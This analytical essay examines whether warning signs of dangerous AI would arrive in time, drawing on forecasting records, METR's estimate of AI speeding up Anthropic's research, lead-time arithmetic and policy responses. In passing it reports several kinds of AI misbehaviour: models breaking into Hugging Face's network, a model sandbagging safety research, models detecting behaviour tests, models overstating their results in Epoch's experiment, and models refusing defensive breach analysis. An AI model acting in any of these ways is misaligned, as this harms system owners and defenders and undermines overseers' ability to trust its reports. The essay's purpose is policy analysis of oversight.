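AI developers are in a much better position to notice warning signs than the CIA was in 1949, when its analysts did not know that the first Soviet reactor was already running. Developers can test their own models at any stage of training and read the records of what the models did.

Outsiders see much less. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR found most useful, because other companies might copy Anthropic's techniques. That reason is plausible, but it would apply to almost any evidence that a company was making unusually fast progress. Governments and the public would therefore know least about the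 companies closest to a dangerous ability.

Tests before release also come too late for harm that a model causes inside the company or during testing. The public first learned of one such case in July 2026, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an unknown AI system had broken into its network. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including one it had not yet released (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

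New laws could make the companies somewhat more transparent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend early warning systems, mandatory incident reporting and legal protection for whistleblowers, because these would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. Such rules would make it harder for a company to keep a known danger secret, but would do nothing about a danger the company had also missed.

### Will people read the signs correctly?

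Evaluations are the best safeguard against misreading warning signs as Israel did in 1973. If a company decides beforehand what result would count as dangerous, its staff will find it harder to explain that result away.

The test still has to measure the right thing. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the company's tests it was partly "predicting" cases that doctors had already spotted.

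AI tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that some tests of AI manipulation only measure whether a model can get people to change an opinion or give up a £20 bonus. Success at this is weak evidence that a model could talk somebody into a crime. Tests can also miss a danger if models behave differently during them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #194*, reports that one leading model underperforms on safety research tasks.

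Yudkowsky and Soares think developers would struggle to learn even from a failure that everyone noticed. In 1967, a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant pipe. Six of the next seven missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers train their models rather than designing each part, so they cannot trace bad behaviour to its cause in this way and instead retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare.

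In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano accepts that developers have to get safety right on the first attempt that really matters, but he thinks they can learn a lot from experiments and failures before then. Narayanan and Kapoor add that developers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception. These methods make a bad result more informative, but a good result is harder to interpret because either a safe model or one that hides its abilities well could produce it.

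### Would a small disaster move governments?

Many people who work on AI policy hope that a limited disaster, often called a warning shot, would lead to action. *Preparing for a warning shot* gives the main reason, which is that governments are "often reactive by design". After a disaster, campaigners can ask politicians to respond to something that has happened instead of acting on a prediction. The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986, for instance, led to two international treaties on nuclear accidents within five months.

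*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) examines what such an event would need to achieve this. It would have to come early enough and be sudden, shocking and unexpected. People would have to blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody would need to have a suitable policy ready. The likeliest disasters each seem to fail at least one of these tests:

| Possible disaster | Why people would notice | Why governments might not restrict AI |
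|---|---|---|
| A pandemic started with AI's help | It would be sudden and deadly | AI's role would be hard to prove, and scientists would want AI to help find a cure |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack on essential services | It would disrupt everyday life | Such attacks are already familiar, and companies would offer AI as the defence |
| Military use of armed robots or drones | The pictures would be shocking | Their use has grown gradually, and armies that see them work want more |

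A government might also direct its response at the wrong target. Yudkowsky and Soares note that the United States responded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks. Some officials had already wanted to do that, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a disaster helps whoever has prepared for it.

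The treaties after Chernobyl fit this pattern, because the IAEA already existed and had the experts to draft them. The American response to the Hugging Face break-in fits it too. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. The bill cited the break-in, but its draft was dated three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

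Small incidents can also lead people to ignore the danger. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that inquiries into major accidents always find earlier warnings that people ignored because nothing terrible had followed. Hindsight exaggerates this pattern, but people do learn to dismiss warnings this way, as Israel's analysts did in 1973.

Governments may take the dangers of AI seriously without a disaster. *Warning shots* (2026) points out that they took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one, and argues that politicians will do the same with AI once they realise that it threatens their own lives. The nuclear example is only partly encouraging, because officials who learned that an atomic bomb was possible responded by building one. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament, but they could not agree on the details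 and built thousands of weapons. A government that believes the warnings about AI may likewise decide that it has to build advanced AI before anyone else does.

This premise looks the weakest of the five. It depends less on what AI does than on whether someone has a response ready, and people can still prepare one before a disaster.

### Would there be enough time?

Narayanan still expects human work to limit the pace of change. In a September 2026 note, he observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster. People still do the parts of the job that nobody can write down as a task. He thinks this bottleneck also keeps humans in control but could disappear if AI improved itself with no humans in the loop, and he would like governments to regulate that kind of self-improvement.

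The same example also shows that adoption can be fast. Programmers handed over most of their coding to AI within a few years, long before it transformed their output. A criminal or spy does not need to wait for an industry to reorganise, since one copy of a capable model may be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators could be too late if people adopted AI very quickly for important tasks, so they suggest tracking the rate of adoption.

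Gradual progress does not guarantee enough time to respond. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares gradual progress to the face of Mount Everest, which has no sudden jumps but nobody would want to ski down. The economic model it discusses predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them.

Christiano has come to a similar view of the danger. In November 2026, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He also doubted that companies were good enough at assessing risk to notice when things started to go wrong. Mowshowitz (2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*) remarks that, apart from the timing, this is close to what Christiano might have described ten years earlier. So the leading advocate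 of gradual progress no longer treats gradual progress as a reason to expect enough warning.

A simple calculation shows how the margin depends on speed. Suppose a company can measure a dangerous ability, such as skill at breaking into computers, and sets an alarm at some fraction of the dangerous level. Then

lead time = doubling time × doublings left after the alarm level − delay before the next test

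If the ability doubles every four months and the alarm is set at a quarter of the dangerous level, two doublings remain, which take eight months. If the company tests every three months, the model may pass the alarm level just after a test, and up to three of those months are gone before anyone knows. That leaves five. If the response takes six months, the margin is

8 − 3 − 6 = −1 month

If the ability doubles every two months, the two doublings take only four months and the margin falls to −5. The company can improve this in several ways:

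| Change | Margin if the ability doubles every 4 months | Margin if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 month | −5 months |
| Test every month | +1 | −3 |
| Set the alarm at an eighth of the dangerous level | +3 | −3 |
| Cut the response to three months | +2 | −2 |
| Make all three of these changes | +8 | +2 |
| Halve the speed of progress | +7 | −1 |

Slowing progress helps more than any other single change. The next most helpful change is a lower alarm level when progress is slower and a quicker response when it is faster. Halving the alarm level gains one doubling time of warning, which is shorter when progress is faster, and it causes more false alarms. Preparing the response in advance saves three months at any speed and adds no false alarms.

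These figures assume that progress is steady and that the company knows at what level the ability becomes dangerous. If the first doubling takes four months but the second takes only two, the margin drops from −1 to −3 months. Such a speed-up is realistic, since METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in a year as they previously would have in two. If the ability becomes dangerous at half the level the company expected, only one doubling is left after the alarm, and the margin is −5 months even if that doubling takes four months.

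A company could respond to the alarm by stopping work on more capable models, so it would need only enough time to decide. Christiano warns that a pause may not work for long because laboratories' security is too weak. Somebody could steal the model, or the methods for building it, and continue the work while the company waited. He therefore wants companies to pause now and secure their work before the most dangerous period begins.

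People can also settle the response beforehand. A commenter on *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests asking politicians and military leaders to agree that a particular event would call for action. Neustadt and Fineberg made much the same proposal about swine flu. Such an agreement might save months of argument, though leaders could still decide later that what happened was not the event they had in mind.

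AI may also shorten the time needed to respond. Google DeepMind expects that a period of accelerating progress could leave "very little calendar time to react", and plans to use AI to speed up its safety work, which would help with technical fixes. Forethought expects AI advisers to help officials as well, but thinks that human thinking and institutional schedules would still slow decisions.

How much of this matters depends on whether progress will be that fast, and informed people disagree. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI will rapidly improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029, and Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agree that either probability is high enough to require a plan.

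### How far past cases apply to AI

In the military cases, the enemy was trying to hide. Viruses do not hide on purpose, though people can spread them before feeling ill. AI could be harder to watch than either, because a company may conceal its progress from rivals and a model may conceal its abilities from the company. But AI developers have an advantage that military analysts lacked, because they can copy a model, run it thousands of times and look inside it. How much this helps depends on how well researchers understand what they find.

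Inspections in Iran gave good warning while they lasted because independent inspectors could weigh the uranium. AI has no agreed unit of danger, and the developers run most of the tests themselves. Their position is closer to that of the IMF's staff before 2008, who felt they could not criticise the fund's largest shareholders. A company has a reason to play down a result that would delay a profitable product. It may also have a reason to exaggerate, since investors like to hear that a model is powerful. Salvaggio notes that METR's report came out shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion.

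Cybersecurity is the field where AI has most clearly helped defenders as well as attackers. In Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), Hugging Face reports that AI helped it detect the July break-in and reconstruct what had happened. The leading American models refused to analyse the attack because their safety rules blocked such work, so the company used a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that restricting AI can leave defenders worse off. But this was a fairly easy case for defence, because the company could repair its own network without anyone else's permission. AI would save much less time where the response needs a new law or a treaty.

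Past cases are a better guide to AI misuse than to loss of control over AI. Outbreaks, bank failures and break-ins recur, so people can count their mistakes and improve, as American analysts did with false alarms about nuclear programmes. AI-assisted crime will probably give people the same chance. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about superintelligence, nobody would be able to learn from the first complete failure.

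## How AI forecasts and safety tests have done as warnings, 2021 to 2026

Forecasts estimate when AI will gain an ability, and tests check whether a model has it yet. A forecast does more harm if the ability arrives earlier than expected than if it arrives later, as with estimates of rivals' weapons.

### The contests of 2021 and 2022

In August 2021 the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started a contest to predict the best AI scores on four tests each June until 2025. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions up to postgraduate level. The other two tests involve recognising actions in videos and recognising pictures that someone has altered to fool the model. *AI forecasting one year in* compares the first forecasts with the results:

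| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 57% | 68% |
| Actions in videos | 73% | 75% |
| Altered pictures | 70% | 67% |

The forecasters did well on the videos and were slightly too optimistic about the altered pictures. When the contest began, the best score on MATH was 7%, and they expected AI to reach about 50% in 2025. A Google model reached that level in June 2022, with a score far above the range they had thought likely for that date. Steinhardt suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, but nobody had recorded such researchers' predictions in advance.

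Forecasters made new predictions after seeing these results. *AI forecasting two years in*, on Steinhardt's blog Bounded Regret, scored the new predictions in 2023, and the best groups had become much more accurate. Yearly results had helped them correct their mistakes, as regular reviews had helped American analysts of nuclear programmes correct theirs.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 included experts and superforecasters, who are people with a proven record of accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored its 169 participants on 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, but both underestimated AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the chances they had assigned to scores as high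 as those AI achieved:

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9% | 21% |
| MMLU | 7% | 25% |
| QuALITY, on understanding long texts | 20% | 44% |

The same general improvement in language models raised all the scores, so the three mistakes were not separate. But forecasters were also wrong about the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. The typical superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal standard in 2035, and the typical expert expected it in 2030. AI reached it in July 2025.

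### The jumps of 2026

Progress has since sped up. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that players must work out without instructions. Humans could solve all of them, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

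AI developers may improve fastest on whatever the popular tests measure. The Remote Labor Index is a better guide to practical ability because it measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a professional's. Mazeika and colleagues reported a best score of 2.5% when they introduced it in October 2025. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3%. The model still failed on most projects, but a company that tested AI on such work in late 2025 and planned to test again two years later would have missed nearly all of this change.

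Scores near zero give little warning. In March, nobody could tell from a score under 1% whether AI would take eight months or eight years to solve most of ARC-AGI-3. A useful indicator has to start changing well before the danger arrives, which usually means including easier tasks that weaker models can partly do.

Combining many tests helps, but progress can change speed even on a combined measure. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speedup starting in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length before answering. Anyone who had extended the earlier trend would have expected each new level later than it came.

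Specialists in mathematics were also surprised. The exponent of matrix multiplication describes how quickly the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers grows as the tables get larger. Since 1969 researchers had lowered it from about 2.81 to 2.37, and many expected its true value to be 2. As Andreas Maier recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (2026), OpenAI published a faster method in October 2026. In November it released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, so no method can achieve a lower one.

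The size of this jump depends on the trend it is measured against, as with AI Impacts' steamship. At the average pace since 1969, the improvement from 2.37 to 2.25 would have taken about 15 years. Researchers gained only about 0.004 in the 34 years after 1990, and at that pace it would have taken nearly 1,000 years. Mathematicians could not have learned from either trend that the answer they expected was wrong.

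### Forecasts that ran too fast

Some forecasters have expected too much of AI. In March 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by the following year. In October 2025 the best agent failed on 97.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That came true for some teams, but not across the industry. By September 2026, as Narayanan observed, AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, so the forecast was perhaps a year too early.

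In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate their own research during 2027. When the group checked the scenario early in 2026, it found that the progress it could measure had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The group had already begun to expect automation later than in the scenario.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their timeline again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now forecast that an AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, the group member who expected the fastest progress had given even odds that this would happen before 2029. Other forecasts had been later still. In August 2025, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* suggested that AI might match human researchers on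 months-long projects in "under a decade". In February 2026, a METR researcher's simple model put almost complete automation of AI research in about 2032, according to METR's *Notes*.

These examples are well-known statements rather than a full count, so they do not show how often people expect AI too soon. The two contests are better evidence, and the largest errors in both came from expecting AI too late. But a planner needs a date that stays roughly the same long enough to act on, and even the best-informed forecasters have recently moved theirs by a year or more within months.

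### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The latest change came mainly from a measurement at one company. If AI helps researchers build better AI, every other warning time becomes shorter, so Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. The company's models must be improving, or the company must expect them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI doing research, not to computing power growing faster.

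METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated the speed-up at a factor of about two. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen people at the company. They based the public part of their estimate on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, which let them include models the company had not released.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models on the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous nineteen months (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up.

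A threshold of two is hard to apply when the estimate could reasonably be 1.1 or 2.9. The company could pass it many months before anyone could prove it, or seem to pass it because of a few unusual scores. It could instead act once the upper end of the range reaches two, but that would cause more false alarms.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra shows how this could be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods, so if only the methods speed up, they have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the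 square of the improvement in methods:

2² = 4 to 3² = 9

Cotra raises this to about ten, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The polls are consistent with METR's lower figure, but they are weak evidence because people often misjudge their own productivity.

The result surprised people who study this closely. Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI alone, five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Even their most aggressive forecast had given that less than a 4% chance. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Mowshowitz himself was not surprised, and says people inside the companies had been reporting much the same. The forecasters may have been less wrong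 than they think, because METR would not have been surprised if the true speed-up were as low as 1.3.

### What the public learned, and when

Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from properly checking METR's conclusion. The redacted material includes estimates of progress in methods and details of the bottlenecks that might slow research. METR could say where it relied on this evidence but could not show it.

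The company's earlier reports had been less reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risk of AI automating research. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the evidence inadequate, because the report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also warned that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it, a possibility the report had omitted.

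The same problem arose in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's next report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

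Anthropic's statements then changed within a few days:

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| Early November | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 9 November | Its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it, though this is uncertain |
| 10 November | The company has met it |

Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the last two statements can both be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

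Acting on an expectation makes sense when the goal is early warning, but outsiders cannot check an expectation as they could check a test score. If METR's suspicion about July is right, the public also learned of the crossing almost four months late, in a period when Anthropic was making about as much progress each month as it used to make in two.

### Evidence of slower progress

Google DeepMind's October report, described in Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), reached a different conclusion about the company's own research. It found no significant speed-up, even though AI was writing most of the company's production code. The company's internal index of AI abilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One new model scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more computing power and investment.

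By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive there, was saying that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Things may have changed in a few weeks, or the standard used in the report may have been stricter than the one used in the interview. The companies also use different indexes, so nobody can say exactly how far apart they are. METR's lower figure for all developers at least suggests that Anthropic is not typical.

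In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested a harder ability, inventing a new training method. It let two models run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments and asked them to match a recent human-invented method they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' reports overstated their results.

This does not contradict METR, which also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. AI can speed up researchers by writing code and running experiments while the researchers still supply the best ideas. Epoch's result is evidence that AI could not fully automate the work in October, but not of how long that will remain true.

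Epoch also can't get a reliable result by repeating the test on newer models. Two of them did better partly because their training data included the method. Once an invention appears in training data, evaluators can no longer use it to test whether AI can invent something, so they need a steady supply of unpublished discoveries.

### Why the tests are getting harder to use

Evaluators are also running out of tasks that models fail. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection early in 2026, so METR could not put a firm upper limit on its ability. It was therefore unclear whether progress had accelerated or the measurements had become less precise. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had described capabilities relevant to AI R&D as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model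 capabilities are improving rapidly*.

Tests can also overstate abilities. METR found that the people maintaining the software would have rejected about half of the AI solutions it examined that had passed a popular programming test. The *Notes* also describe a November study of 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do. Recent models were increasingly able to distinguish the two kinds, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. If a model detects a behaviour test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will act elsewhere.

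Realistic tests in biology can take a long time. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet and 76 to use only the internet, then watched them attempt laboratory tasks related to making a virus from its genetic code. Four people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five without it.

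The researchers found no significant difference, but with only nine successes in total, they could easily have missed a real one. Their analysis of the separate tasks suggested AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. The trial is still better evidence than a written exam because it measured how well people did hands-on tasks.

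The results were also out of date when they came out in February 2026, because they covered models from mid-2025. By September Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the company's lower biology threshold, which covers help with known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers new kinds. Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden change.

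That doubt seems justified. A company can test a model only after training it, so if a new generation gains a dangerous skill that the last one lacked, tests can detect the skill only after the model has it. The company can still withhold the model from the public, so the warning can help prevent misuse by customers. But it comes too late for any precaution that depends on never having built the model, such as preventing its theft.

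### How quickly companies and governments responded

The first of the five premises of adequate warning has held up best. Rising scores, faster research and company records were all signs that AI was becoming more powerful, and some appeared earlier than forecasters had expected. The findings about encryption are a partial exception, but a lack of signs does not explain why people have done so little so far.

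Governments can act quickly when they already have the legal power. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models were available again on 1 July. The government later persuaded OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Such measures can keep a model away from criminals for a while, but withdrawing a product does not by itself stop a company from using the model in its own research.

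AI companies have started to restrain themselves, though only slightly. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for the industry to slow down, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day, according to Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using each new leading model to improve later ones. He proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

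Forecasters have estimated how much time these measures would gain:

| Measure | Estimated delay to the most powerful AI |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks | 2-3 days |
| A 14-day wait for each new model | 37 days |
| A 60-day wait for each new model | 126 days |

The first estimate, from the AI Futures Project in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is of the delay to dangerous abilities. Anthropic's smaller experiments and other companies' work continue during those six weeks. The other two estimates, from Gould and Bostock (2026), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, are of the delay to superintelligence. Gould and Bostock explain that a wait gains so little because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

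All three figures are rough because they depend on the AI Futures Project's models of AI progress, and the project's forecasts had just failed badly in November. The project also wants a full pause, so it has a reason to stress how little smaller steps achieve. But arithmetic supports its general point about the 14-day wait. If superintelligence is six generations of models away, as Häggström (2026) supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, six such waits would delay it by only 84 days, even if all research stopped during each one.

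Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen the evidence, believed it and had the authority to act on it, yet his company's measures would gain perhaps a tenth of a year. He goes no further mainly because he thinks that a pause is impractical and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. These may be good reasons, but the fourth premise, that a warning will move people to act, still looks like the weakest of the five. Anthropic could stop training a model within days, so a long response time doesn't explain why it isn't doing more.

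Congress does have a long response time. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, none of which had become law by 4 December. The draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI abilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress had passed it that day, they would have begun in June 2028. If AI can replace human researchers by the end of 2027, as the AI Futures forecasters expect, the lead time is about 13 months and the margin is

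13 − 18 = −5 months

If that ability arrives in 2032, as the simple model from February predicted, the same law would start with about four years to spare.
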